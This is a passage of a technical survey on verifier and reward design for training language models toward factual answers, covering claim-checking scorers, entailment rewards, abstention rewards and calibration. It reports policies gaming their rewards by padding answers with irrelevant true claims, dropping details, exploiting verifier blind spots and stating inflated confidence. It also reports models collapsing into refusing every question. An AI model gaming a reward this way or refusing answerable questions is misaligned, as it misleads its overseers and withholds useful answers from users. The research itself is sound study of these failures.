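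Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured how inaccurate the resulting judgements can be. Freelance fact-checkers checked biographies generated by three systems against Wikipedia, claim by claim. ChatGPT then labelled the same claims true or false, first without any reference text and then with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The table gives the share of claims counted as supported.

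| Author of the biographies | Human checkers | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged answers from memory, it gave InstructGPT nearly twice the score it should have. Giving ChatGPT passages to consult removed most of the excess, although most of its remaining mistakes were still false claims accepted as true. Newer judge models have more knowledge than the ChatGPT of 2023, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, still consider a judge model alone inadequate for long answers, because it can hallucinate too.

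### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The usual alternative for long answers is to extract the claims, retrieve evidence for each one, label each claim against its evidence, and combine the labels into a score. FActScore, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore all follow these steps but carry out each one differently.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
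| Extract | Every statement, one sentence at a time | As FActScore, then rewrites vague claims and drops irrelevant ones | Only claims that evidence could settle |
| Retrieve | Passages from the person's Wikipedia article | Several Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| Label | Supported or not supported | Supported, unsupported or irrelevant | Supported or unsupported |
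| Combine | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

FActScore splits sentences into individual facts because a single sentence often contains both true and false claims. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. The score assumes that every fact matters equally, that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The method also requires identifying the right article to check against. *FactBench* (2024), which applied the method to ordinary user requests, had to look up the five closest Wikipedia topics for each claim.

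A claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear enough when the checker already has the right article, but it makes a poor search query. SAFE therefore uses a language model to replace vague references with names and then to check whether each claim is relevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran these steps on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of the claims, more than half of which were relevant. They also found that SAFE split text too finely. It counted a single remark, that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, as four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

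VeriScore extracts claims from each sentence, reading up to three sentences before it and one after so that it can fill in names. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of cases.

SAFE and VeriScore both penalise answers that say too little. If an answer contains T claims and the checker finds S of them supported, then

precision P = S / T

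recall at K: R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K, the claim budget, is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose the policy answers "Who is Ingrid Solvang?", a question about an invented architect, with ten claims, and the checker searches for each.

| Claim | True? | What the search finds | Label |
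|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She is an architect | Yes | Several profiles | Supported |
| 2. She was born in Bergen | Yes | A profile | Supported |
| 3. She was born in 1951 | No | A profile giving 1957 | Unsupported |
| 4. She studied in Trondheim | Yes | A profile | Supported |
| 5. She designed a library in Stavanger | Yes | A news report | Supported |
| 6. The library opened in 1994 | Yes | A news report | Supported |
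| 7. The library won a national prize | No | A snippet naming it among the entries | Supported |
| 8. She taught evening classes in the 1980s | Yes | Nothing | Unsupported |
| 9. She has two sons | No | Nothing | Unsupported |
| 10. Bergen is Norway's second-largest city | Yes | An encyclopaedia | Supported |

Seven of the answer's ten claims are labelled as supported, so precision is 0.7. With K = 14, recall is 7/14 = 0.5 and F1 is 0.58. With K = 7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.82. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims.

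Seven of the ten claims are true, so the precision of 0.7 is correct, but only because the false acceptance of claim 7 and the false rejection of claim 8 cancel out. Min and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately, but a checker built on a much smaller model estimated the overall precision of InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies more closely, because its false acceptances and false rejections offset each other. This is good enough for comparing systems, but a method such as RLFH attaches a reward to each claim, so these errors would encourage the model to include the invented prize and discourage it from mentioning the evening classes.

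### Why a supported claim is not the same as a true and useful one

Claims 3 and 9 are false, while claim 8 is true but poorly documented, and all three get the same label. Poorly documented claims like claim 8 may be common. Annotators working with Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims "unsupported".

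Song and colleagues then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check. One, about the web framework Angular, proved true when they read the full page instead of the search engine's snippet. Further searches on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. Nobody knows how many of the rest were true, so a reward that penalises unsupported claims will count against many that no one has shown to be false. It also favours facts that web pages state explicitly. FSPO avoids part of the problem by giving a sentence 0, rather than −1, when the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true.

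Snippets can also lead a checker to accept a false claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case where SAFE ran five searches on one claim, got repetitive results, and wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

Claim 10 is true and supported, but it contains no information about Solvang. If the policy added ten more supported claims about Norwegian cities, precision would rise to 17/20 = 0.85. With K = 14, recall would reach 1, and F1 would rise from 0.58 to 0.92. Chen and colleagues saw this happen early in their training experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

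The choice of scoring method can change published scores substantially. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with five factuality methods and found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judging model also changed the results more than any training method did.

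Claim checking is also slow and expensive, even when models do it. The original version of VeriScore, which called OpenAI's models, cost $1,038 for 400 answers, so a training batch of 1,000 answers would cost about $2,600. Chen and colleagues made it practical for reinforcement learning by switching to an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and running the steps in parallel. This cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

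### Asking whether a document supports a summary

When the answer should come entirely from a given document, the verifier doesn't need to search. An entailment model takes the document and a sentence from the answer and, in one pass, estimates the probability that the document supports the sentence.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a textual entailment model as a reward for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. In the supervised training data, each article's opening sentence served as its summary, but that sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article. Earlier work had found that only about 20% of these reference summaries were fully supported, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

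The reward was the logarithm of the entailment model's probability, applied at the last token. A KL penalty kept the policy near the supervised model. The entailment reward was weighted by 1 − α and the penalty by α. Training used a value network and GAE, as PPO does, but used a plain policy-gradient loss. The policy and the entailment model each had 11 billion parameters.

| | Supervised model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
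|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Summaries people find fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Summaries people find cover the main points | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The α = 0.2 run sampled less varied summaries during training. With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that people found fully supported doubled, so human ratings improved along with the reward. The summaries also became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues followed 60 summaries through training in a run with α = 0.2 and examined what had changed when the entailment model's verdict switched, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the policy had left out a detail, such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a more general one. A shorter summary makes fewer claims that could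 be wrong, and the raters liked these summaries, judging them more concise and better focused.

A policy with 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion did worse. It learned to write summaries half as long as the reference summaries, and Roit and colleagues regard this as reward hacking.

The entailment model was much more lenient than the human raters throughout. Of 39 summaries from the best policy that raters found unsupported, 28 had a small invented detail, typically a name, number, place or job title. One called a man an ambassador, though the article never mentioned his job. The entailment model accepted most of these, perhaps because it relied on information from its training instead of the article.

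### Learned reward models

A reward model scores an answer without consulting any source. Developers fit its scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, using this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it. No particular score separates true answers from false ones, and an answer can score highly because it is accurate, detailed or pleasantly written.

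Collecting the comparisons is expensive, but scoring each new answer then takes little compute. Roit and colleagues compared their entailment reward with an earlier system whose reward model had learned from human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The entailment model accepted 94.6% of that system's summaries, 94.1% of those from Roit and colleagues' own supervised model, and 99.4% of those from the policy trained with the entailment reward. The preference-trained summaries averaged 37 tokens and the entailment-trained ones 27. The acceptance rates favour the entailment-trained policy because the same model supplied its reward, but that policy also scored higher than the preference-trained system on a separate question-answering measure, by 77.6 to 74.2. Training on human preferences seems to have increased length more than accuracy. A reward model's errors also tend to matter more the harder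 the policy trains on it.

### The model's own consistency

A model tends to give the same answer each time when it knows a fact and different answers when it is guessing. Tian and colleagues used this to build a scorer that needs no outside source, and compared it with one based on Wikipedia. Their 2023 method, FactTune, was an early demonstration that automatic scores could make a model more accurate without human labels.

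For the consistency score, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from an answer and turns each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 16 of the 20 answers are "cello", the score is 0.8. The original answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

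This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is correct. If a biography says Yo-Yo Ma was born in New York and 16 of the 20 new answers say Paris, the New York claim still scores 0.8. A false claim scores 1 if the model repeats it in all 20 answers.

The other scorer was FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a fine-tuned Llama model checking them against Wikipedia. In both cases, Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, marked the higher-scoring answer in every pair as better, and trained with DPO. These are the results for Llama-2 7B, in facts per answer:

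| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical answers, correct | Medical answers, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with consistency scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on Wikipedia scores produced more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. Training on consistency scores mainly removed errors, but also removed a few correct facts. But with the older Llama-1, it slightly increased the number of wrong facts on medical questions, from 6.3 to 6.9.

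FActScore served as both the reward and the test for the Wikipedia-trained models, so Tian and colleagues also asked people to check the Llama-1 answers. For biographies, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% by human judgment and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84% by human judgment and from 53% to 81% by FActScore. The human checks confirmed an improvement on both tasks, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by about ten percentage points.

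Consistency is still used as a training signal. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH, a 2026 method that samples several answers to each training question, estimates from their agreement whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, and uses that estimate in a PPO reward.

### Why training seeks out false acceptances

Training can still work when a verifier makes many random mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this with a single quantity, J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. As long as J is above zero, correct answers earn more reward on average and wrong ones gradually disappear, and noise only slows this down.

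*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar tolerance of verifier errors in a programming task where verdicts were deliberately corrupted. The best average score was 0.878 when the verifier accepted half of the wrong programs and rejected 5% of the correct ones, and 0.896 when it accepted 5% of the wrong programs and rejected half of the correct ones. With 5% errors of each kind, it was 0.892. Most settings had only one run, so differences this small mean little, and the paper warns against concluding that either kind of error is generally worse.

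Real verifiers, however, tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 1% are wrong but use a vague wording that the verifier always accepts, and the remaining 69% are wrong and always rejected. The false acceptance rate is 1/70, or 1.4%, so J is high, at 0.89. But a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9, while the vague answer receives 1. A policy that maximised this reward without a KL penalty would eventually give the vague answer every time.

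The policy often learns to avoid systematic false rejections. If a matching rule rejects "the early Polish state" and accepts "Poland", the policy will sometimes say "Poland", earn the reward, and learn to prefer that wording. The same process makes wrongly accepted answers more common. False rejections do lasting harm when the verifier rejects every way of stating a true fact, as with the evening classes above, because the policy then learns to leave the fact out.

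The summarisation results fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, people found 72.7% of the summaries unsupported in some respect, while the entailment model accepted 63.9% of all summaries. Even if it accepted every supported summary, it must also have accepted at least half of the unsupported ones. After training with α = 0.1, people found only 43.4% unsupported, but by the same calculation the entailment model accepted at least 88% of the unsupported ones. Both estimates assume that the 100 summaries people rated were typical of the full test set. Training had removed many of the errors that the entailment model could detect, leaving mostly errors that it could not.

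A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to verify mathematical answers, and it became better at recognising correct ones in a fixed test. But when it served as the second check in training, the policy averaged 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when an ordinary model of the same size was used. Some fine-tuned verifiers were easier for a policy to exploit, despite being more accurate on the fixed test. Developers therefore have to measure the verifier's false acceptance rate on the policy's current answers, and measure it again as those answers change.

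## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

Once the verifier has separated correct answers from wrong ones, the developer has to choose the reward for each, and for saying "I don't know". These three rewards determine how likely the policy's answer must be to be correct for answering to have a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b*, and an abstention earns *c*. If the policy's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, then answering earns *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. Answering pays when this is more than *c*, so *p*(*a* + *b*) must exceed *b* + *c*, which gives

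p > (b + c) / (a + b)

Suppose the policy's best guess on an obscure question is right 30% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing has an expected reward of 0.3 and abstaining gets 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the expected reward for guessing falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better.

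Published methods differ considerably in the threshold they set. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, compared two rewards that differ only in the value of an abstention. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, gives a full point for not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose an error penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which lets an examiner choose any threshold *t*.

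| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Kang and colleagues, first reward | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Kang and colleagues, second reward | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| KnowRL, correctness part | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| Kalai and colleagues | +1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | t |

Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. Taking a point off for errors is therefore equivalent to giving half a point for abstaining and nothing for errors. A heavy penalty for errors does not discourage guessing if abstaining receives the same penalty, as in the third row.

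The verifier's mistakes shift the threshold. If its false acceptance rate is *f* and its false rejection rate is *g*, a threshold of *t* becomes (*t* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *g*). With TruthRL's reward and a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers but makes no other mistakes, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the model's chance of being correct is above 37.5%, instead of 50%. If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers, the threshold falls to zero, and even a guess with a small chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

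### Changing only the abstention reward

Kang and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Llama 2 7B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. The policy could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E, on MMLU or by saying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. The reward for abstaining was −3 in one run and 0 in the other.

They also measured how unfamiliar each test question was to the pretrained model. For TriviaQA, this was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples. Both trained models tended to answer familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost three points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the model that scored zero for abstaining did so more often. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than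 losing three points but worse than scoring zero. Both models therefore shifted toward the choice with the higher expected score, as the rule predicts.

Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call a "blind guess". When the pretrained network has no useful information about a question, fine-tuning has difficulty teaching it the answer. Fine-tuning can more easily teach it the response, or mixture of responses, that does best on average across all such questions, and the model then gives that response to new unfamiliar questions. The reward determines this response in reinforcement learning, while in supervised fine-tuning it is the mixture of answers in the unfamiliar training examples.

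Their supervised experiments show how specific the fallback can be. When the correct options for unfamiliar MMLU training questions were half B and half C, the model drifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions. On TriviaQA, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned without regard to familiarity, the model abstained without regard to familiarity too. This makes Schulman's worry about imitation more exact: a model that imitates specific answers to questions it can't answer learns to give specific-sounding answers by default.

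The policy can apply the break-even rule only to groups of questions it can tell apart. If it gets 25% of unfamiliar questions right but cannot distinguish those from the rest, a threshold of 0.6 leads it to abstain on all of them, including the quarter it would have got right.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most public tests of language models use the scoring in the first row of the table. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

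The paper's formal result generalises the zero threshold. Abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

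Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so a method that reduces hallucination by making a model abstain can appear to make the model worse. To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The first two columns of figures below show ordinary accuracy. For the last two, the question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for each error.

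| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model and raised every penalised score. It also helped when the examiners applied the penalty without telling the models, so penalising errors is enough to remove the disincentive. Stating the scoring rule in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, instead lets one model guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are harmful. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the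 Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that combining such scores over many thresholds gives a reward for stating numerical confidence.

A weakness of open rubrics, as the paper acknowledges, is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to follow the rubric in tests and still guess in ordinary use.

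The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting this safeguard, but not how much hallucination in current models comes from such decisions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but don't separate them experimentally.

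Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations only partly to incentives and trace their origin to pretraining. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which its own probabilities would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. In this sense, generating only valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They also derive a simpler bound for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make them. Later training can break that assumption, and the scoring of abstentions matters at that stage.

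*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies to the September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues and rejects its diagnosis. It argues that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, so incentives can change only the form hallucination takes, and eliminating it requires adding something to the architecture. This may be right about elimination, since no reward gives a model perfect knowledge of what it knows. But a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the architecture does not force it to make false statements. Whether the model states a falsehood or abstains matters a great deal to a reader who might rely on the answer, even if nothing else inside the network has changed.

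### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Reinforcement learning allows a direct test of the incentive, because a trainer can change the reward and keep the model and the questions the same. Wei and colleagues did this with GRPO. One version gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other, TruthRL proper, gave 0 for an abstention instead of −1. They evaluated both on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

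| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| **With documents** | | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

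Training with the two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, the trained model gave more correct answers than the original model but also more wrong ones. In the same setting, TruthRL was correct 5.7 percentage points less often than the two-valued version and wrong 42.8 points less often. With documents, the differences were 7.8 and 28.9 points. The only intended difference between the two versions was the value of an abstention, so this is strong evidence that the incentive matters, at least for models of this size.

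The break-even rule also applies within each GRPO group. Suppose the policy responds to a question eight times, with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The average reward under TruthRL is −3/8, so an abstention has a raw advantage of +3/8 and becomes more likely. With four correct answers, one wrong one and the same three abstentions, the average is +3/8, and abstaining becomes less likely. In general, abstaining becomes more likely whenever the success rate among the group's attempted answers is below the break-even threshold. Under the two-valued reward, abstentions and errors both earn −1, so they always have the same advantage, and a single correct answer in the group makes that advantage negative.

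Wei and colleagues also tried to teach abstention by imitation. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct, and fine-tuned on the result. When tested without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B then abstained on 79% of questions. Its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. The same model trained with TruthRL had a similar error rate, 12.9%, but answered 18.6% correctly. The fine-tuning data used "I don't know" only for questions the model never got right, but the model learned to abstain on many others too.

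Models trained with TruthRL still gave wrong answers to some questions they should have refused. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts together, Llama without documents gave 8.2% correct answers and 16.0% wrong ones, so it would have scored higher by refusing every question. Wrong answers also outnumbered correct ones for Qwen without documents and for both models with documents, though by much smaller margins.

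### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward gives an abstention the same score whether or not the policy could have answered the question. Wei and colleagues tried a variant that gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly, and −1 for any other response to them. FAITH, the PPO method that estimates what the model knows from the agreement between its sampled answers, makes finer distinctions.

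As Amatya and colleagues describe it, FAITH measures the consistency of the sampled answers and their semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread over more distinct meanings. It uses these statistics to place the question in one of four states, according to whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it. FAITH writes the state into the prompt and adds +2, +1, −1 or −2 to the PPO reward, depending on the state. The trained model also needs a state in its prompt for new questions, so a separate estimator predicts one.

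This makes it possible to reward a refusal when the model doesn't know the answer without also rewarding one when it does. However, this depends on the estimate, which can be wrong when the model consistently gives the same false answer, as can FactTune's consistency score. The estimator can also make further mistakes on new questions.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the current GRPO group to estimate whether the model can answer a question, so questions do not need to be labelled as known or unknown beforehand. The method is for questions that come with retrieved documents. In a preliminary test, the researchers sampled further attempts from Llama 3 8B on questions where it had abstained. Success rates were low on many of these questions, but the model was right more than half the time on some and nearly always on a few, so it had sometimes abstained when it could have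 answered correctly.

CalibraRL counts the correct answers C and the wrong answers W in the group, leaving out abstentions. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates that prior with the counts to get a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution. From this it computes *q*, the probability that the policy's true success rate on the question is below one half. Under the default settings, an abstention earns 0.5 × (2*q* − 1).

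| Correct | Wrong | q | Abstention reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.99 | +0.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.94 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.44 |

An abstention earns a higher reward after six failures than after one, because six failures justify it more strongly. CalibraRL scores an answer by starting from +1 if it is correct or −1 if it is wrong, then subtracting half the Brier score. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, not a number written in its answer. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores about −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.3 scores about −1.05.

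GRPO already adapts to the question to some extent, since a fixed reward of 0 gives abstentions a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. CalibraRL mainly changes the size of that advantage. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, and ignoring the confidence penalty, an abstention gets a third of the correct answer's advantage with a fixed reward of 0 and about 60% with CalibraRL's reward. This should reduce guessing faster, but it also means that training favours the one correct answer less strongly over refusing.

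Zhang and colleagues report that their method achieves higher precision and fewer hallucinations than strong competing methods, and reduces average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. The method changes both the answer reward and the abstention reward, so these results cannot be attributed to the adaptive abstention reward alone.

### Collapse into refusal

If the reward for abstaining is too high, the policy can learn to refuse every question. In comments reported by IBM, Kate Soule, who manages the company's Granite models, described wrong answers and constant abstention as opposite ends of a spectrum, and noted that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful either.

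Refusing everything earns more than answering everything when the policy's average accuracy is below the break-even threshold. It is the best available strategy if the policy cannot recognise any group of questions on which its accuracy is above the threshold. Suppose half the training questions are easier ones that the policy gets right 75% of the time, and the other half are hard ones that it gets right 5% of the time, so its average accuracy is 40%. Each strategy then earns the following average reward per question:

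| Strategy | Correct answers only | TruthRL | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Answer only the easier half | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

Answering only the easier half of the questions scores best under both TruthRL's and KnowRL's rewards. But under KnowRL's reward, a policy that starts by answering everything can gain 0.80 by learning to refuse everything, and only another 0.125 by then learning which questions to answer. Under TruthRL's reward, the gains are 0.20 and 0.25. Refusing everything is also much easier to learn, because the same phrase works for every question.

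Once the policy refuses every time, it is hard to get it to answer again, because it no longer produces the correct answers whose higher reward would reinforce answering. A GRPO group of identical refusals gives no learning signal, and PPO's signal fades once the value network predicts the abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues note that CalibraRL has the same problem, since a group of abstentions contains no answers from which to estimate reliability.

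KnowRL shows that the reward arithmetic alone is not enough to predict whether a model will collapse into refusals. It argues that training needs a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to stay stable. In reproductions by Amatya and colleagues, every run that skipped this stage or used the released learning rate collapsed, but a run with the supervised stage and a different learning rate did not, even though the thresholds were the same in all of them. KnowRL also rewards format and the facts in the model's reasoning, which could shift the balance between answering and abstaining.

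The danger increases with the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models under stated scoring rules equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Without the safeguard, all four averaged below zero and would have done better by refusing every question. A policy with similar accuracy, trained on those questions with those penalties, could at first raise its reward by learning to refuse everything. Lowering the threshold or including more questions that the policy can answer reduces this incentive.

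A model can have a high refusal rate without having collapsed. After training with TruthRL, Qwen abstained on 91% of MuSiQue questions when it had no documents, but it had answered only 7.9% of them correctly before training. A developer can check whether refusals are justified by telling the model to answer anyway and grading its answers. The two SimpleQA tests of GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this check. When the model was told to guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly nine in ten of the answers it had withheld were wrong.

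## Rewarding correctness and stated confidence together

A refusal can withhold a useful guess. If the policy's best guess is that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, "Paris, 60% sure" helps the reader more than "I don't know", provided that such answers are right about 60% of the time. Training a model to answer this way requires a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the policy states, and PPO with an ordinary reward model can make a model's confidence less reliable.

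### How ordinary PPO can damage calibration

In an early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained model with the finished one on part of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Kang and colleagues also used. Confidence here means the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D, not a number it wrote down. For the pretrained model, these probabilities matched the share of correct answers almost exactly, with a calibration error of 0.007. The error was 0.074 for the finished model, which the plot labels "ppo".

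The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it cannot show how much of the damage PPO caused. The damage also seems easy to undo on multiple-choice questions, where Band, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that temperature scaling fixes it. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. But most readers see only the model's words, and rescaling token probabilities does not correct a model that writes "I am certain" too often.

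In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked several models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the supervised models they came from spread their ratings more widely.

Leng and colleagues suspected the reward model and tested it with pairs of identical responses, one ending with a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) and the other with a random low one (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether people had originally preferred the response or rejected it. When the better of two different responses carried the low rating and the worse one the high rating, the reward model scored the worse one higher much more often than before. A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward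 by writing "Confidence: 10" after every response.

They propose two repairs. PPO-M changes the reward model. The trainer makes a confident and an unconfident copy of both responses in each preference pair, then fine-tunes the reward model to score the confident copy higher for the preferred response and lower for the rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The software removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets a score r̂ for what remains, and computes

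r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

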